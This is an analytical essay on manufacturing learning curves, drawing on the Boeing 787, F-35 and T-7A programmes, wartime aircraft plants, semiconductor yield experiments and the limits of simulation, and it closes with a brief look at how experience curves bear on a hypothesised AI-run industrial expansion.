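When Boeing launched the 787 in 2004, it planned to change how it built aircraft. Suppliers in Japan, Italy and the United States would design and build large sections, mostly of carbon-fibre composite, and install the wiring and ducts. Boeing's workers in Everett, Washington, would then join the sections in as little as three days. Boeing modelled the parts and the assembly steps digitally, and held a "virtual rollout" in December 2006. It promised to deliver the first aircraft to an airline in May 2008.

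The 787 that Boeing unveiled in July 2007 was largely an empty shell. Aerospace fasteners were so scarce that workers had held parts of it together with temporary ones, which they later had to replace. Some sections had arrived without their wiring and other systems. Workers had found a gap of about 0.3 inches between the nose and the next section, which came from a different supplier. In late 2008 Boeing announced that it had to replace about 3 percent of the fasteners on its first aircraft because workers had installed them incorrectly.

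A structural test in 2009 exposed a design error. Composite layers near the join between the wing and fuselage began to separate at a lower load than computer analysis had predicted, so Boeing had to reinforce the area. Boeing delivered the first 787 to an airline in September 2011, more than three years late.

Outsourcing also made it harder to learn from the early aircraft. When a section arrived unfinished, workers in Everett had to do work planned for another factory, often out of order and without the right tools. This gave Boeing's crew practice that the supplier's crew needed, since the supplier was supposed to do those jobs on later aircraft. In 2009 Boeing bought the South Carolina factory that made the rear fuselage sections. In its accounts for June 2026, Boeing (2026) also records paying $8.4 billion for Spirit AeroSystems, which makes the 787's nose, although quality problems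 on the 737 were a more pressing reason for that purchase.

### Deferred production cost

Boeing does not publish the labour hours for each 787, but its accounts contain an indirect record of how costs have changed. Boeing's *Commercial Airplanes Unit Cost vs Program* explains that the company normally uses program accounting, which bases the cost of each sale on average profitability over a set number of aircraft (the accounting quantity). Unit-cost accounting would instead charge each sale with what that particular aircraft cost to build. Under program accounting, early aircraft cost more than the average, and Boeing records the excess as *deferred production cost*, an asset it expects to recover from later aircraft that cost less than the average.

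On the 80 percent learning curve that starts at 100,000 hours, the average over an accounting quantity of 100 aircraft is about 32,700 hours. The first aircraft therefore adds about 67,300 hours to the deferred balance. Each later aircraft adds less, until about the 32nd takes roughly the average. The balance then peaks at about 420,000 hours, and the remaining 68 aircraft bring it back to zero.

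If the company expected to sell 150 aircraft instead of 100, the average would drop to about 28,800 hours, and the company would defer more of the cost of each early aircraft. The balance therefore depends on forecasts of sales and future savings as well as on what has happened in the factory.

In 2011 Boeing expected the 787's balance to peak at about $20 billion. It passed $28 billion in early 2016, when the company had delivered nearly 400 aircraft. By the end of 2019 it had fallen below $19 billion, and Boeing was building up to 14 aircraft a month. The fall is good evidence that 787s had become much cheaper to build, but it does not show how much of the saving came from Boeing's workers, because the company was also pressing suppliers for lower prices and selling more of the larger versions.

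### Gaps in the fuselage

In 2020, after delivering more than 900 787s, Boeing disclosed that some joins between fuselage sections did not meet its specifications. Workers fill gaps at these joins with thin spacers called shims. They may leave a gap unfilled only if it is no wider than five thousandths of an inch, about the thickness of a sheet of paper, on a fuselage 19 feet across. Boeing found shims of the wrong size and inner surfaces that were not smooth enough. Inspectors then found similar defects in other parts of the aircraft, and Boeing delivered very few 787s between late 2020 and August 2022.

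The digital model could not have prevented this, because sections that match on screen can still leave a gap once a supplier has made them. Experience did not prevent it either. Workers notice a misplaced hole because the bolt won't go in, but an aircraft with a slightly oversized gap goes together normally, so they could repeat the mistake hundreds of times until someone measured the join. The automobile plant that Levitt and colleagues studied improved quickly partly because its staff recorded every defect they saw. Any hours that 787 workers saved by leaving gaps unfilled would also have looked like learning, as the hours saved by hurried welding did at the Liberty yards.

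In October 2021 Boeing was building only about two 787s a month while it inspected and reworked finished ones, according to AviTrader (2021). It expected about $1 billion of abnormal production costs and soon doubled that estimate. Boeing charges such costs to the current period, as it did during the 737 MAX halt, so they do not increase the deferred balance. It also recorded a loss of about $3.5 billion on the programme at the end of 2021. The deferred balance fell below $12 billion that year, but most of that drop probably came from this loss rather than from lower production costs.

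### The 787 in 2026

Since then the balance has grown again, to $13.9 billion at the end of 2025 and $14.4 billion at the end of June 2026. By then Boeing had delivered 1,289 aircraft out of an accounting quantity of 2,000. The balance grew by roughly $14 million for each of the 40 aircraft Boeing delivered in those six months. On a smooth learning curve it should have been shrinking, because aircraft this late in a programme should cost less than the average. For the balance to reach zero, the remaining 711 aircraft would have to cost, on average, about $20 million less than the amounts Boeing charges against their sales.

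The balance can grow even if workers have not forgotten how to build the aircraft. Boeing raised the accounting quantity from 1,900 to 2,000 early in 2026, which can increase deferrals, and its suppliers faced inflation and shortages. Experience also saves much less at this stage. At eight aircraft a month, a year of production adds only about 7 percent to cumulative output. On an 80 percent curve, that would cut hours per aircraft by a little over 2 percent, and a modest rise in the price of parts could offset the saving.

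Boeing began raising 787 output to eight a month in late 2025, but had to slow the factory briefly in April 2026 when parts ran short. It later reported that production had stabilized at eight, still far below the 14 a month of 2019. It delivered 62 in the first nine months of 2026, or about seven a month (Boeing, 2026). CAPA's *Boeing confirms production updates for 737, 787 and 777-9* (2026) reports that Boeing aims to build ten a month in 2027 and expects to complete a second assembly building that year.

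Regulators have become more confident in Boeing's inspections. In July 2026, Boeing (2026) told investors that the Federal Aviation Administration had authorized it to resume issuing airworthiness certificates for all 787s. But faster production is still too expensive. For the third quarter, Boeing (2026) reported an operating margin of minus 6.5 percent in its commercial division, partly because it expected future changes in production rates to cost more. That figure covers all of its airliners, so it does not show how much the 787 contributed.

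### Building the F-35 before testing it

In the F-35 programme, confidence in computer models also encouraged the Pentagon to order aircraft before flight tests had shown that the design worked. This overlap between development and production is called *concurrency*. Some overlap is normal, and it gets aircraft to squadrons sooner and lets the factory start learning earlier. But tests can then reveal a fault after the factory has built it into many aircraft.

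Suppose that fitting a stronger part adds 100 hours on the production line but takes 600 hours on a finished aircraft, because workers first have to remove other parts. If testing reveals the weakness before production starts, fixing 300 aircraft takes 30,000 hours. If testing reveals it after the first 200 are finished, the total is 130,000 hours.

The Pentagon ordered the first production F-35s in 2007, only months after the first prototype flew. Flight testing for the aircraft's initial development continued until 2018. By March 2024, when the Pentagon approved full-rate production, Lockheed Martin had delivered nearly 1,000 aircraft under low-rate production contracts.

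Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, called the early start of F-35 production "acquisition malpractice" in 2012. He explained that planners had assumed modelling and simulation were good enough for flight tests to find few problems. But in a durability test of an F-35B, a bulkhead cracked after about 1,500 simulated flying hours of a planned 16,000. The first hook on the F-35C did not reliably catch the cable on a carrier deck. The engineers' computer models of both parts had not predicted how the parts would behave in use.

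Officials at one stage estimated that correcting known faults in aircraft the Pentagon had already bought would cost about $1.7 billion. That is small compared with the programme's total cost, but retrofits also take aircraft away from squadrons. Like the work at the wartime modification centres, retrofit labour does not appear in the factory's learning curve.

### F-35 prices and hours

The Pentagon buys F-35s in numbered lots. The price of an F-35A, including its engine, fell steadily from lot 10 to lot 14:

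| Lot | Price of an F-35A, in dollars of the time |
|---|---|
| 10 | $94.6 million |
| 11 | $89.2 million |
| 12 | $82.4 million |
| 13 | $79.2 million |
| 14 | $77.9 million |
| 15 to 17, average | $82.5 million |

Between lots 10 and 14, the price fell by 18 percent while the total number of F-35s on order roughly tripled. That is a fall of about 12 percent per doubling before allowing for inflation, somewhat more than the 9 percent that Bongers estimated from earlier purchases. The price then rose by 6 percent during a period of high inflation and smaller orders, and the later lots also included new computers. These are negotiated prices, so they are only a rough guide to production cost.

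Labour hours seem to have fallen faster than price. Lockheed said in early 2019 that direct labour per aircraft had dropped by about 75 percent in five years. Total deliveries had risen from about 100 to about 350, which on an 80 percent curve would have reduced hours by only a third. If the company's figure is right, automation, a faster production rate or unusually disrupted early production must explain much of the difference. Although the aircraft was designed entirely digitally, it still needed far more labour early in production than later.

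### The unfinished upgrade

The computers that Lockheed added in 2023 are part of an upgrade called Technology Refresh 3, or TR-3. They provide the processing power for Block 4, a larger package of new weapons, radar improvements and electronic warfare systems. The factory could install the hardware, but the software was not ready. The Pentagon refused to accept new F-35s for a year, until July 2024, and then took them with a truncated version of the upgrade (Defense One, 2025). GAO attributed the TR-3 delays partly to unstable software and a late central processor with quality problems.

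Lockheed delivered 110 aircraft in 2024, all of them late, according to AVweb's *F-35 Continues to Face Major Delays*. The average delay was 238 days, up from 61 the year before, according to GAO figures reported by KERA News (2025). These figures exaggerate any slowdown on the assembly line, because finished aircraft had to wait until the Pentagon would accept them. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) found that the Pentagon had paid the contractors hundreds of millions of dollars in incentives over several years, even as deliveries became later.

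Block 4 has slipped even further. In 2018 the Pentagon planned to finish 66 new capabilities by 2026, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Narrows F-35 Upgrades to Stabilize Schedule as Costs and Shortages Rise*. It now plans to finish a smaller set in 2031, for at least $6 billion more than its original estimate.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report* states that the newer aircraft still could not fly in combat in 2026. Air Force officials told GAO that accepting them was one reason the fleet's readiness fell in 2025. According to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), the share of F-35s able to fly at least one of their missions fell from 67 percent in 2021 to 44 percent in 2025, though shortages of spare parts and corrosion also contributed. The price or labour hours at delivery are a poor measure of learning for these aircraft, because the manufacturer delivers them unfinished.

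### The T-7A's digital promise

The T-7A Red Hawk, built by Boeing and the Swedish company Saab, became the US Air Force's main example of digital engineering. The companies flew their first prototype in December 2016, about three years after starting the design. Boeing claimed that its methods had cut assembly hours by 80 percent, halved software development time and improved first-time engineering quality by 75 percent. When it unveiled the first aircraft for the Air Force in 2022, it again credited digital engineering with "significantly reducing the time from design to first flight" (I-Connect007, *Boeing Unveils First T-7A Red Hawk Advanced Trainer Jet*, 2022).

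Much of the saving in assembly was supposed to come from full-size determinant assembly. Machines drill the fastener holes to their final size before assembly, so workers can line up the parts by matching the holes. Workers then need fewer fixtures and don't have to drill through clamped parts. In 2021 Boeing reported that its workers had joined the front and rear sections of a T-7A in less than 30 minutes. They could not have done this if the sections had needed much trimming, so it is good evidence that the method can reduce fit problems.

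The claimed 80 percent reduction in hours is harder to assess. On an 80 percent learning curve, a plant normally has to build nearly 150 aircraft before hours per aircraft fall that far. However, Boeing compared its hours with those of older programmes and did not publish the underlying figures. It had also built only a handful of aircraft, so it could not know how hours would change in regular production. The claimed 75 percent increase in quality is also ambiguous. If it refers to the share of engineering work that was right the first time, that share must have been at most about 57 percent before, because a 75 percent increase from any higher level would exceed 100 percent.

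Boeing nevertheless bet heavily on the aircraft, winning the contract in 2018 with a price of $9.2 billion, less than half of what the Air Force had once expected to pay. It immediately recorded a loss of $400 million. By 2026 its losses had reached $3.2 billion, according to Breaking Defense's *Inside the secret struggles of the Air Force’s T-7 Red Hawk* (2026). In its accounts, Boeing attributed the largest addition, $1.77 billion in 2024, mainly to higher estimates of what suppliers would charge.

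Savings in assembly cannot offset increases like that for long. If assembly is a tenth of an aircraft's cost and purchased parts are two-thirds, cutting assembly hours by 80 percent saves 8 percent of the total, and a 12 percent rise in the price of parts cancels that saving.

### Why the T-7A is late

GAO (2023) found in May that the T-7A trainer was nearly ten years behind its initial estimate. The Air Force had started the programme in 2011, seven years before it chose Boeing, so Boeing's methods cannot have caused much of the delay. Breaking Defense attributes more than two years of delay to the company's struggles. Defense One's *Tardy Training Jet Reveals Limits of Digital Design, Air Force Says* (2023) reported that the aircraft had still "revealed its limits" as a showcase for digital design. At that point the Air Force had not solved problems with the ejection system, the flight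 software or the simulator.

Production of the T-7A has slipped too. Under the 2023 plan, Boeing would start building the first four production aircraft in 2025 and reach 48 a year in 2030, according to Air Force Times' *GAO blasts T-7 delays, cites tenuous Air Force-Boeing relationship* (2023). The Air Force did not approve production until 23 April 2026, which allowed a $219 million contract for the first 14 aircraft and related equipment, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force greenlights T-7A Red Hawk for production following Milestone C* (2026).

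Testing will continue long after that. GAO reported in July 2026 that Boeing and the Air Force would not finish most developmental testing until April 2028, and some lower-priority work until May 2029. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026) lists GAO's reasons as extra engineering analysis, unfinished software and a shortage of flyable test aircraft. Too few maintenance workers and spare parts had kept the aircraft on the ground.

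The T-7A therefore has some of the F-35's concurrency, but on a much smaller scale, since the first order is for 14 aircraft rather than hundreds. GAO warned in 2023 that overlapping phases would increase the cost of any problem found in testing. Air Force officials say they knowingly accepted this risk because keeping the 60-year-old T-38 trainer in service was also risky.

Several of the problems that Breaking Defense describes concern records of the aircraft as built. An internal Air Force presentation found that Boeing had not required its suppliers to provide certain data on parts whose failure could cause a death or the loss of an aircraft. Without the data, officials cannot be sure that those parts meet their specifications. The gap affects the first 82 production aircraft, which Boeing expects to build by 2031. Boeing had also not passed on a requirement for suppliers to record changes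 to each aircraft's configuration. Without those records, workers can order the wrong part or waste time on maintenance.

An anonymous government source told Breaking Defense that a key problem was Boeing "not knowing what they built", which made minor faults slow to resolve. Rodney Stevens, the Air Force executive in charge of training programmes, said that such missing data is common and that his office is working with Boeing to fill the gaps. Even so, the problem undermines a main promise of digital engineering, that engineers could trace any part through its whole history. It also limits how much a complete model of the intended aircraft can help mechanics, who may not know which version of a part is installed.

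The exterior panels also leak, so the T-7A could not fly in rain in mid-2026. This is an ordinary design or manufacturing fault that a simple water test can reveal.

### Design errors and other failures

The main problems in the three programmes had different causes, and better digital design would have helped with only some of them:

| Problem | Where the failure lay | What would have revealed or prevented it |
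|---|---|---|
| 787 wing join, F-35B bulkhead | Engineers' predictions of stress or wear | Earlier physical tests, or more accurate analysis |
| 787 fuselage gaps | Manufacturing and inspection | Measuring the finished joins |
| 787 missing fasteners and unfinished sections | Supply and the management of suppliers | Earlier orders and slower outsourcing |
| F-35 retrofits | The decision to produce before testing | Fewer aircraft in the early lots |
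| F-35 TR-3 delays | Software and a supplier's processor | Finishing both before putting them on the line |
| T-7A missing data | Contracts with suppliers | Requiring the data at the start |

None of these problems is a clash between two parts, the kind of error engineers are best at finding on screen. That may mean the digital models worked. Auditors investigate delays and overruns, so their reports contain few examples of mistakes that engineers caught early. A list of failures is therefore a biased sample for judging digital design, just as a manufacturer's press releases are.

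Officials who have criticized the T-7A still see value in digital engineering. Kendall, by then Secretary of the Air Force, said in 2023 that it had been overhyped but could still save around 20 percent of time and cost. Stevens said that digital tools had sped up the T-7A's design and made its faster assembly method possible. In a 2026 review of the B-52 bomber, GAO recommended that the Air Force assess the benefits of using digital engineering on that aircraft.

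Kendall's estimate is much lower than Boeing's 80 percent, but the two are not directly comparable because his covers whole programmes and Boeing's covers only assembly hours. Both could be right if digital design makes assembly much faster but does little to speed up testing, software and supply. Boeing could test its claim by publishing the assembly hours for each production T-7A alongside those for an earlier jet at the same unit number.

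## How far learning can be sped up

A manufacturer can speed up learning by building more units each month, by learning more from each unit, or by solving production problems before it builds the first one, as Boeing tried to do on a computer with the T-7A. Building faster takes a plant down the same learning curve in less time. The other two methods lower the curve, so the plant reaches a given cost after fewer units.

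### Faster growth

On an ordinary learning curve, time matters only because output accumulates over time. If cumulative output starts at n₀ and grows at a steady rate g, it reaches n₀ × e^(gt) after time t. Putting this into the power law gives

cost = A × n₀^(−b) × e^(−bgt)

so cost falls at the rate b × g. Output that doubles every month has a continuous growth rate of 69 percent a month. With the exponent of 0.322 for an 80 percent curve, cost falls at a continuous rate of 22 percent a month, which leaves 80 percent of it at the end of the month. A plant whose output doubled every year would take a year to make the same saving.

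Halving the cost on this curve takes 3.1 doublings of cumulative output. A plant that has built 1,000 units must therefore build about 7,600 more, whether that takes three months or thirty years.

Exponential growth is hard to sustain. If cumulative output doubles every month, the plant must build as many units each month as in its whole previous history, and after a year it will have built about 4,100 times as many as at the start. In the wartime labour records that Lafond and colleagues assembled, cumulative output doubled only about every four months, even during an exceptional national effort. A plant that raises its monthly output once and then holds it steady benefits much less. It reaches each later point on the curve sooner, but its cost still falls more and more slowly.

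### Forgetting while output grows

A plant that forgets has a ceiling on its experience if output is constant, but not if output keeps growing. Suppose monthly output q grows at the rate g, and the experience stock loses know-how at the rate d. Once growth has been steady for long enough, the stock grows at the rate g too. New output must then supply that growth and also replace what the plant forgets:

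q = (g + d) × experience stock

Without forgetting, d is zero, so cumulative output equals q / g. The share of cumulative output that survives as usable experience is therefore

usable share = g / (g + d)

The L-1011 retention factor of 0.96 a month corresponds to a continuous loss rate of 4.1 percent a month. If output doubles every year, it grows at a continuous rate of 5.8 percent a month, and the plant retains 5.8 / (5.8 + 4.1), or about 59 percent, of its accumulated experience. On an 80 percent curve, cost is 0.59^(−0.322), or 1.19, times as high as it would be if the plant forgot nothing.

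This share stays the same as long as the growth rate does. Usable experience therefore doubles whenever cumulative output doubles, and each doubling still cuts cost by 20 percent. On logarithmic scales, forgetting raises the line without changing its slope. Faster growth makes the increase smaller:

| Time for output to double | Fall in cost per year | Usable share of experience | Extra cost due to forgetting |
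|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2% | 12% | 96% |
| 5 years | 4% | 22% | 63% |
| 1 year | 20% | 59% | 19% |
| 3 months | 59% | 85% | 5% |
| 1 month | 93% | 94% | 2% |

An analyst with data from a period of steady growth would see a normal learning curve and could not tell that the plant was forgetting. The forgetting would become visible only when growth changed. If output went from doubling every year to doubling every five years, the usable share would gradually drop from 59 to 22 percent, and cost would eventually be 37 percent above the old learning curve at the same cumulative output.

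### Aircraft plants under pressure

These calculations assume that a plant learns as much from a unit it builds quickly as from one it builds slowly. To test this, researchers need plants whose output surged for reasons other than their own efficiency. Ilzetzki looked for such surges in the monthly records of 61 American plants that made 83 models of aircraft during the Second World War.

He first found signs of reverse causation. Production lines with more accumulated output than others had already been more productive for the previous twelve months, probably because the government gave more orders to plants it expected to deliver.

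The choice between broad types of aircraft, however, depended mainly on the fighting. In August 1943, for example, the Army Air Forces lost 60 of 376 bombers on a mission that included targets in Schweinfurt, Germany, beyond the range of their fighters. The losses, which had nothing to do with factory efficiency, strengthened the case for fighter escorts. Ilzetzki therefore predicted each line's orders from how many aircraft of the same broad type other plants were making that month. A fighter line counted as having high demand when the country was buying many fighters, whatever the line's own record.

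When demand for a line's aircraft rose by 1 percent, the line produced about a third of a percent more aircraft per hour of labour within a year. Output relative to labour and factory floor space combined rose by a similar amount. If the same relation held for a doubling of orders, labour hours per aircraft would fall by about 21 percent. Allowing for each plant's spending on equipment hardly changed the result, so new machinery is a less likely explanation here than at the Liberty shipyards.

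The gains were larger at plants that were already busy. Ilzetzki measured each plant's capacity use, with 100 percent meaning a full crew working around the clock. Use at the median plant peaked at 52 percent at the end of 1942, compared with about 35 percent in peacetime. After the same increase in demand, labour productivity rose 60 percent more at plants that had started the war with above-median use than at the others.

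Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity". A plant near its capacity limit has more to gain from better methods than one that can fill new orders by running longer. When demand rose, busy plants moved about 10 percent of their production hours to outside feeder plants, while less busy plants did not. Hours per aircraft included this outside work, so the move did not make the busy plants' labour figures look better than they were. Busy plants with high demand also seem to have been more likely to replace custom building with production lines, though Ilzetzki describes the evidence, drawn from news stories and company reports, as suggestive.

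The study is good evidence that a surge in orders can speed up improvement, but it is less clear that accumulated experience was responsible. Monthly and cumulative output moved together so closely that Ilzetzki could barely separate them. Once he allowed for current output, the effect of cumulative output faded quickly. He does not take this as a rejection of learning by doing, because his method predicts current demand better than cumulative demand and because rapid forgetting would produce a similar pattern.

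The busier plants responded more strongly to a given increase in orders, but they did not improve more than the others over the war as a whole, so their record does not show that a manager can speed up learning just by overloading a plant. They were also older on average, although allowing for age did not remove the difference in response. In the version published in 2024, Ilzetzki still concludes that productivity gains were concentrated in plants with tighter capacity.

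The study also does not show that calendar time was unimportant, because Ilzetzki compared production lines within the same month, which removes the effect of anything that improved all of them over time. His data do show that new factory space came into use about nine months after a company paid for it, so a plant that had to grow faster than that had to rely mostly on its existing buildings.

### Faults that take time to appear

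Some information about a product becomes available only after people have used it for a while. Levin (2000), in *Organizational Learning and the Transfer of Knowledge*, studied the reliability of cars using ratings from the magazine *Consumer Reports*. A model became more reliable over its production life, as regularly as costs fall on an ordinary learning curve. But the improvement depended mainly on how much time had passed rather than on how many cars the manufacturer had built.

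Levin attributes the improvement to quality work away from the assembly line and to knowledge that came from outside over time. But at the automobile plant that Levitt and colleagues studied, defects fell with cumulative output, and adding a time trend did not weaken the relation. The two studies measured different kinds of quality problem. An inspector can find a loose bolt the same day, but a part that wears out early may not fail until an owner has driven the car for a year. Building cars faster in the meantime mostly produces more cars with the same weak part, though the first few failures may appear somewhat earlier because more cars are on the road.

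If the lessons from building a unit take six months to reach the factory, the factory always has the experience it would otherwise have had six months earlier. When output doubles every year, the delay covers half a doubling, and cost on an 80 percent curve is 12 percent higher than it would be without the delay. When output doubles every month, the delay covers six doublings, and cost is 3.8 times as high. In both cases, cost still falls by 20 percent with each doubling, but from a higher level.

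Fast growth therefore makes forgetting less important and delay more important. It also puts more units at risk from faults that appear late. If output doubles every month, 98 percent of the units the plant has ever built are less than six months old, so a fault that takes six months to appear could be in nearly all of them. The Pentagon faced a milder version of this problem when it ordered hundreds of F-35s before testing was complete.

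Levin also found that in any given year the newest car models were the most reliable, contrary to the usual advice against buying a car in its first year of production. The improvements in new designs more than made up for the disruption of launching them, and exceeded the gradual improvements to older models. A plant can have more trouble assembling a car whose design will last longer, so this finding is consistent with the rise in defects when the automobile plant introduced new variants. It suggests that a manufacturer can apply some of what it learns only when it next redesigns the product. Making more units of the old model would not bring that redesign forward.

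### Why haste raises cost

In 1989 the management scholars Ingemar Dierickx and Karel Cool argued that a firm usually pays more to build up know-how quickly than slowly, and they called the extra cost *time compression diseconomies*. One of their examples is a business student, who may not learn as much in a one-year course as in a two-year course, even with twice the teaching and effort. They were explaining why a rival cannot quickly copy a firm's advantages by spending more, but the argument also applies to a factory trying to improve faster.

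One limit on speeding up learning is that some attempts depend on the results of earlier ones. Suppose each round of changes cuts cost by 10 percent and engineers need the result of one round to plan the next. Ten rounds in sequence reduce cost to 35 percent of its original level. If ten teams all start from the original process at once, and the plant can adopt only one team's version, cost falls only to 90 percent. If the teams' changes are compatible, the plant can combine them and get much closer to the sequential result. In Muth's model of random search, each attempt is an independent draw, so making them all at once reduces cost as much as making them in sequence.

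Long hours are another drawback of rushing production. *Government Purchases and Plant-Level Productivity* (2020), an earlier draft of Ilzetzki's study, quotes a November 1943 War Manpower Commission report, which says the War Production Board blamed the levelling off of war production partly on "overall production fatigue". But in the median aircraft plant, the average working week fell from nearly 50 hours in 1942 to about 45 in 1943, while productivity surged. The plants therefore did not need ever longer hours to keep improving.

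Running a line faster can also spoil more of its output. *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up* (Terwiesch and Bohn, 2001) includes this effect in a mathematical model of a new production process. If a line starts 1,000 units a week and 90 percent of them are good, it delivers 900. If running it 20 percent faster lowers the good share to 70 percent, it delivers only 840. Cumulative output is then higher if the plant counts units started, even though the plant has fewer good units to sell.

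### Learning more from each unit

A plant can learn from deliberate experiments as well as from ordinary production. In semiconductor manufacturing, engineers run such experiments to raise the *yield*, the share of chips that work. Hatch and Mowery (1998) find in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* that the industry's learning curve results from these efforts rather than being a by-product of volume. If so, a chipmaker that doubled its output without doing more to investigate its failures would gain less than the usual formula predicts.

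Experiments take up machines that could be making products for sale, and Terwiesch and Bohn's model is mainly about this conflict. Suppose a chip plant processes 100 batches a week with a yield of 50 percent, and one week its engineers use 10 batches for experiments whose chips it can't sell. The plant loses the equivalent of 5 batches of working chips. If the experiments raise the yield to 51 percent, it gains the equivalent of 1 batch a week and recovers the loss in five weeks.

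The best time to experiment depends on the product's price and how much longer it will be made. Prices are often highest just after launch, so lost output costs the most then. If chips sold for twice as much during the experiments as afterwards, the plant in the example would need ten weeks to recover the loss instead of five. But an early improvement also applies to more of the product's life. At the higher price, the experiments would be well worth their cost with a year of production left, but not with two months left.

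The value of each experiment also depends on how consistently the plant runs. Bohn (1995), in *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, examined yield data from five chip plants to estimate their *process noise*, the variation that occurs even when nobody changes anything on purpose. Noise can hide a real improvement or make a useless change look successful. A common statistical rule of thumb is that engineers who compare two settings need about

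batches per setting = 16 × (noise / improvement)²

to detect a real improvement about four times out of five. If yield normally varies by 4 percentage points from batch to batch (its standard deviation), detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 64 batches of each setting. Halving the noise reduces this to 16. A consistent plant can therefore run four times as many experiments with the same number of batches, and in this respect learning more from each unit may be cheaper than building more units.

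A manufacturer can run more experiments without making more changes to the production process. Terwiesch and Xu (2004), in *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy*, distinguish between changing the process recipe and learning to run the existing recipe as written. When a manufacturer moves from a small laboratory line to high-volume production, the actual process differs from the recipe in many ways, and removing these differences raises yield and output. Changing the recipe at the same time makes this harder, because staff have to learn a process that keeps changing.

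In Terwiesch and Xu's model, a firm does best to delay process changes when it starts out knowing little about the process, learning is difficult, the product will have a short life and demand is growing steeply. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that the fastest-growing plants should often keep the process unchanged for a time. Wartime aircraft makers had a similar reason for saving design changes for the next block of aircraft. Keeping the process fixed also makes experiments easier to interpret, since fewer other things are changing.

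### Learning before production begins

How much a manufacturer can learn in a laboratory or simulation depends on how well it understands the process. Pisano (1994), in *Knowledge, Integration, and the Locus of Learning*, compared 23 projects in which drug companies developed production processes, some for traditional chemical drugs and others for biotechnology drugs.

Pisano found that companies that put more emphasis on laboratory experiments developed their processes faster in the chemical projects, but not in the biotechnology projects. Chemists had deep theoretical and practical knowledge of their processes, so they could use laboratory results to predict much of what would happen in a factory. People in biotechnology still often described their process technology as more of an art than a science. A laboratory trial that leaves out something important may give precise but misleading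 results, and running more such trials does not help.

The comparison covers only 23 projects, so it may partly reflect other differences between the companies. It also measures how long development took rather than the later cost of each unit. Biotechnology was a young industry at the time, so the result may no longer hold there. But the reasoning is useful for other industries because it implies that learning before doing should become more effective as the science behind a process improves.

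Manufacturers can also miss faults even when they have the relevant information. *How "Learning by Doing" is Done* (von Hippel and Tyre, 1995) traced the early problems with two new machines that a computer manufacturer had developed for its own factories. One machine inspected dots of solder paste on circuit boards, and the other placed components on the boards. Users found 27 problems serious enough to repair and identified their causes. Of these problems, 22 surprised both the users and the developers.

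| Information needed to prevent the surprise | Problems |
|---|---|
| Existed in the factory, but the developers did not know it | 5 |
| The developers had it, but did not see why it mattered | 10 |
| Arose later, as users learned to work with the machine | 5 |
| Arose later, when other staff changed the production process | 2 |

The component placer, for example, used a camera to find metal patterns on each board. It worked in the laboratory on sample boards from the factory, all of which were green. In the factory it sometimes failed, and engineers found that the failures involved light yellow boards. The factory's staff had always known that the colour varied but had no reason to think it mattered. It mattered only because the developers had chosen a camera and lighting that could not pick out the metal against yellow.

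In another case the developers did know that the factory would put solder paste on the boards before the machine placed the components. But they used adhesive tape in the laboratory, because using real solder would have meant complying with rules on hazardous materials. The mounds of paste in the factory turned out to be firm enough to push components sideways.

A more complete simulation could have revealed both faults. In principle, it could have caught all 15 of the problems whose causes already existed, or about two-thirds of the surprises. But the developers would have had to include the right details without knowing which ones would matter. A circuit board's colour, weight, flexibility and many other properties could each affect some part of the machine. The relevant properties also change whenever the engineers change the design. Von Hippel and Tyre therefore expect companies to invest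 more in predicting faults when failures are expensive, as in nuclear power plants.

The other seven problems would have been much harder to predict. Some months after the solder inspection machine went into use, engineers made a plastic coating on the boards slightly thinner for an unrelated reason. More of the machine's laser light then passed through the coating and reflected off metal inside the board, which made the measurements unreliable. No test of the original process could have revealed this, because that process used the thicker coating.

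These proportions come from two machines at one company and exclude any faults the developers caught in the laboratory. Like the list of failures on the 787 and the T-7A, they therefore do not show how much simulation can achieve overall.

Even when a company solves a problem before production, it may not be able to move the whole solution to the factory. Hatch and Mowery find that some of what chipmakers learn while developing a process is specific to the place where they develop it, so they effectively lose that knowledge when they transfer the process. Engineers may have adjusted a setting to suit one machine without knowing that another would need a different one. Tyre and von Hippel (1997), in *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations*, similarly conclude that different settings contain different clues about a fault. An engineer in the laboratory may have better instruments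 for finding its cause, but some clues, such as the yellow boards, are only in the factory.

Moving people between sites, or letting new staff watch an earlier ramp-up, can preserve some of this knowledge. *Tacit knowledge transfer and spillover learning in ramp-ups* found in a laboratory experiment that learning carried over from one ramp-up to the next, and that observing and imitating others helped people learn the new tasks. This supports sending experienced workers to a new plant, as Boeing did with the B-29, but a short laboratory task is much simpler than building an aircraft.

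A trial in the real factory may be the quickest way to find the faults that simulation misses. Most of the problems present when the two circuit-board machines arrived were found within a month of installation. A manufacturer that ran one machine for a month before ordering fifty could correct many of its faults once instead of fifty times. Improvements from users' own experience with the machines took longer.

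## Whether experience curves would slow an AI-run industrial expansion

A manufacturer that expands today has to recruit and train people as well as build factories. Some researchers expect AI systems eventually to do the work of engineers, managers and machine operators. Factories could then make robots that build and run more factories, and the supply of workers would no longer limit output. Experience curves offer a way to estimate how much cheaper the machines would become as more of them were made.

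### From AI-directed workers to robot factories

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar call this loop an industrial explosion in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note. They divide it into three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, for example by watching them through phone cameras and advising each one in real time. In the second, robots replace the workers. In the third, which they call nanotechnology, very small machines build a wide range of structures.

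Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first stage could raise output about tenfold. More productive workers would contribute a factor of two, better-run firms a factor of three, and office workers moving into manual jobs another factor of two. The factor of three for firms looks high. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reports in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* that an American plant at the 90th percentile of its industry produces roughly 50 percent more from the same inputs than the average plant. He attributes only about a third of the spread between plants to things AI could improve, such as management, which would mean a gain of less than 20 percent. However, Davidson and Hadshar were comparing average firms with a more exceptional group.

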